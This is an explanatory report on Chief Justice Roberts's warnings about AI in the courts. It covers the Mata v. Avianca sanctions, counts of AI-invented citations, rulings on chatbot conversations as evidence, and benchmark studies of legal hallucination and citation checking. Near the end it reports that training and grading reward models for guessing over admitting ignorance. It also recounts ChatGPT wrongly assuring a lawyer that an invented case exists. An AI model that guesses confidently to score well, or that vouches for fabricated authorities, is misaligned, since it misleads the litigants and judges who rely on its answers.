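# John Roberts's warnings on AI in the courts: invented citations, bias, privacy and the human judge

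## What Roberts wrote in 2023 and has said since

John Roberts has been Chief Justice of the United States since 2005. He presides over the Supreme Court and chairs the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. He publishes a report on those courts each year on 31 December. He devoted the 2023 report to technology, including about a page and a half on artificial intelligence. He expected AI to help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but warned that it could invent case citations, compromise confidentiality, make biased predictions about criminal defendants and make the law less human.

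The year-end report is a public statement with no legal force. The 2023 report was Roberts's nineteenth, according to U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report* (2023). He uses the series to address "a major issue relevant to the whole federal court system", and an appendix gives the year's caseload figures. His subject in 2022 was threats of violence against judges. Any weight the report has comes from Roberts's office, since he chairs the body whose committees work out policy and draft rules for the federal courts.

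### How a false citation comes about

A hallucination is false output that an AI model presents as fact. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A legal citation has a rigid form (two party names, a volume, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on many thousands of citations can fill each slot with something likely. For a famous case, the likely words are usually correct because they appear together so often. For an obscure point, they may form a citation that looks real but refers to a case no court ever decided. Prediction alone does not check whether the case exists, so either the product has to search a legal database or a lawyer has to look the case up.

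The lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, who wrote a long commentary on Roberts's report, compares a language model to a broken clock. The model's output is sometimes true, but only as a by-product of training it to produce plausible language.

### The AI passage

Roberts spends more than four pages of the Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023) on history before turning to AI. The history runs from goose quills to the Supreme Court's first photocopier in 1969, and it includes a cautionary tale about Mark Twain, who put most of his fortune into a typesetting machine with 18,000 parts. It has six footnotes, one of them to a 1927 typographers' journal, but the AI passage has none and does not name any scholars or studies it mentions. Readers therefore have to judge each warning by its wording and any reason Roberts gives there.

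Roberts described AI as algorithms combined with "enormous data sets" to solve problems, a definition broad enough to include the face recognition that unlocks a phone. The breadth matters because his warnings concern quite different technologies. Invented citations come from language models, while the software that scores defendants is often a far simpler statistical formula.

Roberts gave his first two warnings in one sentence, writing that AI has obvious potential to give lawyers and non-lawyers better access to information, "but just as obviously it risks invading privacy interests and dehumanizing the law". He presented both risks as his own view, in some of the strongest language in the passage, and called them obvious without giving a reason. He never returned to privacy in general, but he argued the point about dehumanizing the law later, when he discussed what judges do.

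Roberts next discussed how AI could help people who cannot pay a lawyer, the benefit he described most fully. Many forms of relief are available only from a court. A person who wants a discharge in bankruptcy, for example, must go to a federal judge. Roberts wrote that "AI can help" people without lawyers through tools that show them which form they need, how to fill it in and where to take it. He endorsed this claim himself, but attributed the larger claim that AI will increase access to justice to "proponents". He named no tool and gave no evidence that people who use one do better in court.

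Roberts then introduced four specific warnings with the sentence that most accounts of the report repeat: "any use of AI requires caution and humility". News reports and commentaries changed its context slightly. Howe's *AI won’t displace human judges, but will affect judiciary* joined it to the risks to privacy and of dehumanizing the law, which Roberts had raised two paragraphs earlier. Calvert's *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts* (2024) turned it into advice for attorneys, though "any use" also includes use by judges and their staff.

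Roberts's warning about invented citations is the one most clearly based on particular events. He wrote that a prominent AI application had made headlines because lawyers relied on it and filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. His only comment was "Always a bad idea." He named neither the application nor the lawyers. In June 2023, a federal judge had sanctioned two attorneys in Mata v. Avianca over citations invented by ChatGPT. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) linked the remark to a more recent episode involving Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer.

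Roberts's next warning, about privilege, is much more tentative. Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those between client and lawyer, from an opponent, and a client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders. Roberts reported that "some legal scholars" had raised the concern that typing a client's secrets into a company's chatbot "might" weaken a later claim of privilege, but he took no position of his own.

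Roberts was similarly noncommittal about risk-assessment tools, software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. He wrote that their use in criminal cases "has generated concerns about due process, reliability, and potential bias". Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and a defendant who cannot find out how the software arrived at a score will struggle to contest it. Roberts did not say who held these concerns or whether he shared them. He may have held back because such questions can reach his own Court.

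The fourth warning concerns public perception. Roberts wrote that, "at least at present", studies show a persistent "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that the public regards decisions by humans, whatever their flaws, as fairer than decisions by machines. He did not claim that this perception was correct.

Roberts began his own case for the human judge with tennis. Many tournaments have replaced line judges with optical systems, and he did not object, because a ball either touched the line or it did not. But legal decisions "often involve gray areas" that call for judgment. A trial judge at sentencing has to weigh the sincerity of the defendant's allocution, a personal statement made before hearing the sentence, and much may depend on a shaking hand or "a fleeting break in eye contact". An appellate judge often has to decide whether a lower court abused its discretion, which is an imprecise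 standard, or how the law should develop where no precedent settles the matter. Roberts reasoned that because AI draws largely on existing information, it "can inform but not make such decisions".

Roberts's appellate example is stronger than his sentencing example. In the appellate example, existing cases do not contain the answer, so someone has to choose one and answer for the choice. The sentencing example assumes that judges can tell sincerity from a face and a voice, and Roberts offered no evidence that they can. He said only that "most people still trust humans more than machines" to read such signs. As with the fairness gap, he appealed to people's confidence in judges when the argument needs evidence of judges' accuracy.

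Roberts ended by writing that many AI applications "indisputably" serve the aim of Rule 1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the "just, speedy, and inexpensive" resolution of cases. He left the question of how AI should be used in litigation to committees of the Judicial Conference, including those on court administration and case management, cybersecurity, and rules of practice and procedure. He proposed no rule himself, set the committees no deadline and stated no preference. The rulemaking later stalled, and officials were moving towards shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Roberts also predicted, with what he said was equal confidence, that "human judges will be around for a while" and that AI will significantly affect judicial work, above all in trial courts.

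### The reception

Much of the early reaction concerned what Roberts had left out. Throughout 2023, critics had attacked the Supreme Court over gifts and luxury travel that some justices had not disclosed, and cases about Trump were on their way to the Court. The Associated Press and Howe both noted the omissions. The legal news site Above the Law (2024) was ruder, suggesting that if judges risked becoming obsolete, unqualified appointees and the justices' vacations were more to blame than AI. These complaints about his choice of subject have no bearing on whether his warnings are correct.

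Elie Mystal, justice correspondent of The Nation, did engage with the argument in *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced* (2024). He wrote that Roberts passed over the important legal questions about AI and worried about his own job. The first claim is overstated, because Roberts named privacy, privilege, due process and bias, if only in a sentence or so each. Mystal is right that Roberts wrote nothing about copyright, or about rules for companies that let AI make decisions.

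Mystal's better point is about the tennis comparison. At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Roberts promised to "call balls and strikes, and not to pitch or bat", like a baseball umpire. In 2023 he gave line-calling as an example of work a machine can take over, and contrasted it with judging. The two comparisons seem to conflict, because if judging were like calling strikes, a camera could do it. They are compatible if the first was a promise of restraint, since an umpire who stays out of the game can still face close calls. But read that way, the umpire comparison doesn't help show that a human should make the calls, so Roberts's argument for human judges rests entirely on the gray areas.

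Mystal argues that law is mostly the repetition of what earlier lawyers said, that AI can already write a competent argument from precedent, and that software that produces the "right" outcome from a set of facts will follow soon. This contradicts Roberts's premise that many appeals raise open questions. Mystal also doubts that the current justices use their discretion impartially, so even if courts need human judgment, these justices may not supply it. The second objection weakens Roberts's case somewhat, because he relied on public trust at two points. Still, confidence in judges generally differs from confidence in nine particular justices, and Mystal himself does not think ChatGPT would make a good justice.

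Butterick does not admire the report, but he agrees with Roberts on this question. He argues that a model reflects the past text it was trained on, while law exists to shape future conduct. His example is that if marijuana were suddenly legalized nationwide, every existing model would guess wrongly about marijuana law until someone retrained it. That example is dated because current models can search for recent law before they answer. His broader point still holds, since searching cannot settle what the law ought to become.

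Butterick has more important complaints, and the report's wording supports most of them. He objects that Roberts treated hallucination as a defect in one product, when it is normal behavior for all language models. Roberts did write of a "shortcoming" in "one of AI's prominent applications", and a reader could conclude that a better product would end the problem. His call for caution in "any use of AI" softens this only slightly, because he doesn't indicate there that language models in general have this fault.

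The second complaint is that Roberts, by grouping AI with typewriters and photocopiers, pictured it being used by judges and careful staff, when most people who use the courts are neither. Butterick expected lawyers and litigants to flood the courts with filings that mix truth and invention, until the effect resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which bogus requests overwhelm a computer system. He also predicted that an invented citation would reach a published court decision within three years. Roberts did consider AI use by people outside the courts. His own example involved lawyers, and he wrote that judges would have to understand the part AI plays in the cases before them. But Butterick is right that the report offers no defenses. It contains nothing about how a court should detect false filings, who should bear the cost of checking them, or what should happen to those who file them.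 Butterick suggested that software make a first guess at whether a brief's citations are accurate, so that judges know which briefs to examine most closely.

Roberts also did not say who is responsible when someone without a lawyer follows bad advice from a chatbot. Butterick asks whether it would be the court that recommended the tool, the company that made it or the litigant who trusted it.

Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, approved of the same pages. He found Roberts "neither alarmist about nor enraptured by AI", which is fair, since the text gives roughly equal room to hopes and fears. He thought invented citations were "readily curable" through compulsory training for lawyers and updated ethics guidance, and he pointed to guidance the State Bar of California adopted in November 2023, which told lawyers to scrutinize AI output carefully.

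Calvert and Butterick could both be right about the technology. A model could keep inventing cases indefinitely without doing harm, provided that whoever signs the filing looks each one up. They disagree about whether large numbers of people will do so reliably. Calvert's remedy of compulsory courses and ethics codes also reaches only lawyers. It leaves out people who represent themselves, who have no bar license to lose and whom Roberts most hoped AI would help.

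### Georgetown and Rice

Roberts turned from AI to judicial independence in the Supreme Court's *2024 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2024), which opens with George III's decree on the tenure of colonial judges. He has made his later remarks on AI in conversations on stage.

At Georgetown University on 12 May 2025, Roberts told graduating law students that AI would transform their profession. He called the prospect of an AI-written opinion in his own voice "a real brave new world", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn’t Be Personal* (2025). He still did not expect a machine to decide whether a defendant goes to jail, a shorter version of his 2023 argument about sentencing. Georgetown Law's *A ‘Basic Proposition’* (2025) reports that he also said the skills of a good lawyer "evolve". When someone asked about cybersecurity threats,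 including those from AI, at a meeting with judges of the 4th Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, he deferred to Justice Clarence Thomas, saying "I do what he tells me to do", as Dallas reports in *Memorable moments from Chief Justice John Roberts’ remarks to 4th Circuit judges*.

He went further at Rice University in Houston on 17 March 2026, in conversation with the federal judge Lee Rosenthal. According to Rice University's *Inside the court*, he said people thinking of law school should realize that "it's going to be a different job", because a lawyer with a research question will just ask AI. "Now, AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers," he added. Business Insider's summary, which Ground News (2026) carried, focused on his concern for young lawyers and on his being "completely befuddled" when his son used AI to make a song about the family dog. He remained as hands-off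 about rules as before. Asked about the Judicial Conference generally, he spoke of "staying in my lane" and trusting the trial judges and other experts on its committees.

Roberts treated false citations in 2023 as blunders that made headlines, but by 2026 he was describing AI mistakes as a normal part of delegating research, much like the mistakes of a junior colleague. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because senior lawyers know roughly how beginners go wrong, by missing a case or misreading one, and can check for those errors. Beginners seldom make up a decision complete with parties, court and page number. A junior lawyer can also explain where a case came from, and could lose their career over a fabricated one. If the comparison holds, it is because someone experienced reviews the work in both cases. Roberts's worry about the job prospects of young lawyers raises the question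 of where those experienced reviewers will come from.

His concern about judges had shifted too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026) reports that he suggested at Rice that judges will need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with what AI tells them, and called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge". The post quotes these phrases without the argument around them, so it is hard to know how far he meant to take the point. Still, in 2023 he had defended human judges by arguing that a machine could not do their work, whereas at Rice he raised the danger that judges who can do the work will defer to the machine. Butterick had made a similar point in his commentary about automation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to a result because a machine produced it.

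## Court records on invented citations and confidentiality

### Mata v. Avianca

Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca*, gave an almost day-by-day account of how invented citations reached his New York court, six months before Roberts wrote about them. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers needed precedents to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

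Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue the point and got an argument that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases" and got summaries of decisions that did not exist.

The firm filed its response on 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not licensed to appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing.

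Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions and explaining that they might be incomplete because they came from an unnamed "online database". ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions. Schwartz admitted this only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Castel questioned both lawyers under oath on 8 June, and on 22 June he imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

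The fake decision that Castel debunked most thoroughly was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", cited as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The correctly formatted citation refers to a 2019 ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Southeast, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Nearly every detail proves wrong when someone looks it up.

| Detail in the fake opinion | What a check turns up |
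|---|---|
| 925 F.3d 1339 | The citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different appeals court |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| A party named Varghese | The court's clerk found no such party since electronic filing began in 2010 |
| A panel of three judges | Two sit on the Eleventh Circuit and one on the Fifth |
| A precedent, "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is at that page |

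The odd panel of judges would not have proved the case was fake, because appeals courts sometimes borrow judges from one another. The text is a better clue, since it starts with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then turns without explanation to an Anish Varghese who could not board an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it. He later asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". This reply could not verify the case, because ChatGPT produced it by the same process of prediction as the citation.

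The fake opinion also cited real cases for points they do not support. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, is about sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed this error.

Castel saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", and he noted that lawyers ordinarily get help from junior lawyers and legal databases too. But Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable check of its law and facts. To impose sanctions, Castel also had to find bad faith, because he had started the sanctions proceeding himself. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. If the lawyer doesn't, the court can penalize conduct that was merely unreasonable. A lawyer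 has no such grace period when the judge starts the proceeding, so the appeals court above Castel requires a finding of bad faith in those cases.

Castel found that both men met the standard. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had not disclosed his failed search, and then told the court that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research when it was the only source of his main arguments. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

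The Michael Cohen episode was in the news when Roberts's report came out. Cohen, who had lost his law license, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison term. He found three cases with Google Bard, a chatbot he took for an advanced search engine, and sent them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the lawyer in Mata), who filed them without checking them. None of the cases existed. In March 2024 Judge Jesse Furman, of the same New York court, criticized the lawyer's carelessness but sanctioned neither man because he found no bad faith. He also refused Cohen's request for early release from supervision.

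### The count since 2023

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI model invented. It listed 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 by 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 there in its update of 10 October. The latest figure is from *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026), which cites 2,203 matters in "one public tracker", almost certainly Charlotin's.

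The database's total has grown about seventeenfold in a year and a half, but the pace of additions has recently leveled off. The database gained a little under three decisions a day between May and December 2025, about five a day from then until mid-May 2026, and about five a day again until October. The leveling off could mean that the problem has stopped accelerating, or just that Charlotin can process only so many decisions.

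Demir dates 1,264 of the 2,203 decisions to 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years, but Charlotin's database held only 712 on 29 December 2025. If Demir was using Charlotin's figures, about 200 older decisions must have been added after that date. The count on any given day therefore depends partly on how much searching Charlotin and his contributors have done.

Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill examined, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The training and ethics guidance that Calvert recommended would therefore miss the larger group. Such guidance has not visibly stopped lawyers either. Their US entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

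Among lawyers, most of the known cases come from small practices. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, looked at 114 cases involving 129 firms. Half the firms were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Such firms may be less able to pay for a full legal database, a problem Steven Schwartz had. But many American lawyers work alone or in small firms, so these figures don't show that small firms make the mistake more often.

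Courts usually do not record which AI tool a lawyer used. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. That supports Butterick's complaint that Roberts had treated invented citations as the fault of one application.

The wording of Roberts's warning is also too narrow because it refers only to cases that do not exist. In 933 of the matters Demir cites, someone relied on a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Those errors are harder to catch because the case turns up in a search, and someone has to read it to find the mistake.

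None of these figures gives the rate at which AI produces false filings. Charlotin says the database does not cover every fake citation. It includes an invented case only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Detection has probably improved, since Avianca's lawyers had little reason to suspect a chatbot in 2023, while opponents and judges now know what to look for. Charlotin also offers software that checks references. Most importantly, nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If that number has risen faster than the number of bad ones, the average AI-assisted filing has become more reliable even as courts see more failures. Each detected case still takes up an opponent's and a judge's time, and Roberts's warning has held up on that narrower point.

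### Penalties

Fines do not seem to have risen much since Mata. Castel's $5,000 fine is above the $3,000 median that Vaquill calculated from 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar amount, nearly all of them imposed later. But the amounts vary widely, and they combine penalties with orders to pay an opponent's legal fees. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The court found that lawyers had covered up the problem by deleting fake cases but keeping the statements of law those cases were meant to support.

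More noticeably, courts are keeping lawyers from practicing. Colorado suspended one in November 2023, and two federal orders within a week in June 2026 also went well beyond a fine. On 3 June, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two immigration lawyers over briefs containing nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. The lawyers had blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. They eventually conceded that their brief writers had "probably" used it without permission. The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before that court for six months. As in Mata, honesty might have reduced the penalty, since the judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted"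 if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first tried to correct the brief.

Five days later, in Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a judge in Mississippi found that both sides in a dispute over a lawyer's fees had filed invented citations. She removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two from out of state from appearing in her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. Courts usually rely on each side to check the other's citations, but when both sides file invented ones, the court has to check them itself.

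Harsher penalties may also reflect other misconduct. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases, but also for neglecting clients and other violations. She might have received a lighter penalty for the invented cases alone.

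Courts cannot suspend self-represented litigants. Charlotin records that courts in Texas and Québec only warned some of them in late October 2025. Courts can also dismiss a claim, as one in Maine did in June 2023, but someone who misunderstood a chatbot can then lose a possibly valid case. Courts therefore have the fewest intermediate penalties for the people Roberts most hoped AI would help.

### Chatbot conversations as evidence

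Courts have since considered the privilege problem that Roberts tentatively warned about. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether an opponent could see what a person had typed into a chatbot. They reached opposite results, partly because they applied different protections. Attorney-client privilege covers only confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Separate rules cover work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy.

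*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner knew he was the target of an investigation when he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defense, which his lawyers had not told him to do. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him, and his lawyers tried to stop prosecutors from reading them.

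Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough on its own. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy at the time that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, because Heppner meant to talk to his lawyers afterward. But Heppner had not used Claude at their direction, and giving them the results later could not make an unprivileged document privileged. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an outside expert sometimes does.

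A footnote in the opinion comes closest to Roberts's warning. Heppner's lawyers said that he had typed in information they had given him. Rakoff answered that even if the information was originally privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This is a serious consequence for a client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a consumer chatbot, and Rakoff's answer goes further than Roberts's report, which used the word "might."

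Rakoff also refused to treat the reports as work product. He read the appeals court's precedents as saying that the doctrine is meant to protect lawyers' thinking, and so covers documents that a lawyer or a lawyer's agent prepared, or that would reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner wrote the reports by himself, and his lawyers conceded that the reports affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

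In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the Eastern District of Michigan, Sohyon Warner was representing herself after her lawyer had withdrawn. Gilbarco, the company she was suing, sought all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused because the company had asked after the deadline for gathering evidence. He also gave reasons that would have applied to a timely request. The federal civil rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit by a "party or its representative", which covered Warner as a party. Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that using ChatGPT did not forfeit the protection, because a person loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

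The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Patti did not hold that attorney-client privilege covers talking to ChatGPT, and he cited the usual rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives the privilege. Work-product protection is harder to waive, so it can still cover a chatbot conversation that has lost the privilege. Warner was also representing herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Rakoff reasoned that Heppner's documents had never qualified as work product, although the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association describes Heppner as having waived both protections by using Claude.

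Judges still disagree about whose thinking the work-product rule protects. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier New York civil ruling that had protected a party's own preparations without requiring a lawyer to direct them. A civil litigant who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on their own could therefore win before Patti and lose before Rakoff. Neither decision binds judges elsewhere. Patti's position has some support, at least for people without lawyers. The court in Morgan v. V2X also treated a self-represented litigant's AI conversations as work product, according to the law firm Bressler.

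Lawyers must keep client information confidential even when privilege doesn't cover it. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how this duty applies to AI. It advised lawyers to learn how a tool handles data before entering anything about a client. If the tool learns from what users type, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before using it with that client's information, because the information could appear in answers to other users. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. The opinion is guidance, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules.

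A lawsuit also gives each side access to the other's confidential material, and judges have begun to restrict what may go into an AI tool. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*, reports that the Morgan court barred the parties from uploading confidential material unless a contract prevents the provider from training on it. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports that the judge in that case barred "open-loop" tools, as opposed to closed and secured ones, for all material exchanged as evidence. Both articles come from Everlaw, which sells software for handling such evidence and stands to gain from these restrictions. The restrictions are also harder on people without lawyers, who will often have only an ordinary consumer account, while a law firm can negotiate a contract with an AI provider.

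## Experiments on AI errors and on trust in machine judges

### How often models invent law

Court records cannot show how often AI invents law. Researchers can measure a rate by giving models a fixed set of tasks and checking every answer. The result depends on the tasks and on what the researchers count as false.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four language models about randomly chosen federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4 gave false answers 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases.

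Vendors of legal research software tried to prevent hallucinations with retrieval. The software searches a legal database, and the model writes its answer from the results. As Demir recounts, Magesh and colleagues (2025) still found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries to such tools, some of which vendors had advertised as hallucination-free. Even when the search finds the right case, the model can misdescribe it.

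In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) more closely reproduced the way false citations reach a court. They collected real filings that contained AI inventions, worked out 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave those prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Each model had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which a person without a lawyer is likely to use. One prompt was a request for an objection on behalf of a woman whose court fees a magistrate judge would not waive, and it listed the facts of her finances.

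The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the name did not match the case at that volume and page. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between those two models (p = 0.001).

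The 6.57% and the earlier 58% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that models became nine times as reliable. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases, many of them obscure, whereas Liu and colleagues let the models choose what to cite, and a model that cites only famous cases will seldom be wrong. Misstating the holding of a real case also counted as an error in the 2024 test but not in the 2026 one, so 6.57% is a lower bound. The range for commercial tools is a share of queries, and the answer to one query can contain many statements.

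The risk that a document contains an invented citation is also higher than the rate per citation. Eight models and 92 prompts make 736 documents, with an average of about 11 citations each. If errors fell at random, a document with 11 citations would contain at least one invented citation about 13% of the time at the 2024 rate and about 53% of the time at GPT-5.1's rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures.

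Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. Their data support a weaker claim, that progress has not been steady, because they tested only one company's free models and the rise in errors after 2024 could reverse. GPT-5.1 cites more obscure cases, but this doesn't explain its higher error rate well, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest rate.

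Their argument about workload is stronger, because it holds even if the error rate falls. The number of false citations reaching the courts is the number of filings, times the citations in each, times the share that are false. Suppose an older model puts 6 citations in a document and 5% are false, while a newer one puts in 20 and 2% are false. Over 1,000 filings, the older model produces 300 false citations among 6,000, and the newer one produces 400 among 20,000. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but there are a third more false citations and more than three times as many citations to check. If cheaper drafting also raises the number of filings to 1,500, the newer model produces 600 false citations among 30,000.

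Those figures are only an illustration, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. The cases these models cite are also harder to check. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, but the typical case in a GPT-4o document as few as 105 times.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Demir tested a small version of it, GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026. He gave ten models passages from court opinions that cite a case and asked them to pick the cited case's holding (the point of law it decided) from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding for 67% of those passages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for 81% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash for 38%.

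These rates measure how readily a model guesses when it should decline to answer, not how often it invents material when drafting. Demir used cheap models at low reasoning settings and gave them no way to look up the case, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. He cites Kalai and colleagues, who trace the guessing to the way developers train and grade models. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. In legal research, a wrong answer does far more harm than an admission of ignorance because it can end up in a brief.

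### AI as a citation checker

Butterick suggested that software make a first guess at which briefs contain false citations. To test that idea, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were language models' statements about what a case had held. The researchers set aside 390 of the 1,300 texts to test the checking models, which could search CourtListener and the web and read the opinions they found. GPT-5 caught the most errors.

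| Error | How it differs from a correct citation | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | It refers to a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one real case and the page to another | 100% |
| Misquotation | One or two words in the quotation are synonyms of the originals | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | The case is real but does not support the point | 83.2% |
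| Wrong page | The case is right but the page within it is wrong | 52.8% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because a made-up series of law reports is easier to spot than a made-up case in a real series. The fake Varghese decision in Mata resembled the latter, since its citation led to a different case. GPT-5 also caught all the errors of that kind.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong (its precision). Its F1 score, which is twice the product of these two measures divided by their sum, was 55.0%. This score stays low if either measure is low. A law clerk using this checker would investigate about three false alarms for every two real errors. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flagged passages.

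Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised fewer false alarms. Its flags were right 76.1% of the time, and it found 62.8% of the errors, for an F1 score of 68.8%. Neither system could replace a person who looks up the case, but a court deciding which briefs to read closely might prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm wastes some time while a missed error can mislead a judge. A court deciding whom to question about misconduct would want fewer false accusations.

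Some of these failures come from the databases. American court decisions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all, and often only commercial publishers have the official page numbers. In the test, 132 correct citations could not be found in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. A litigant who cannot afford Westlaw has the same difficulty checking citations. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search".

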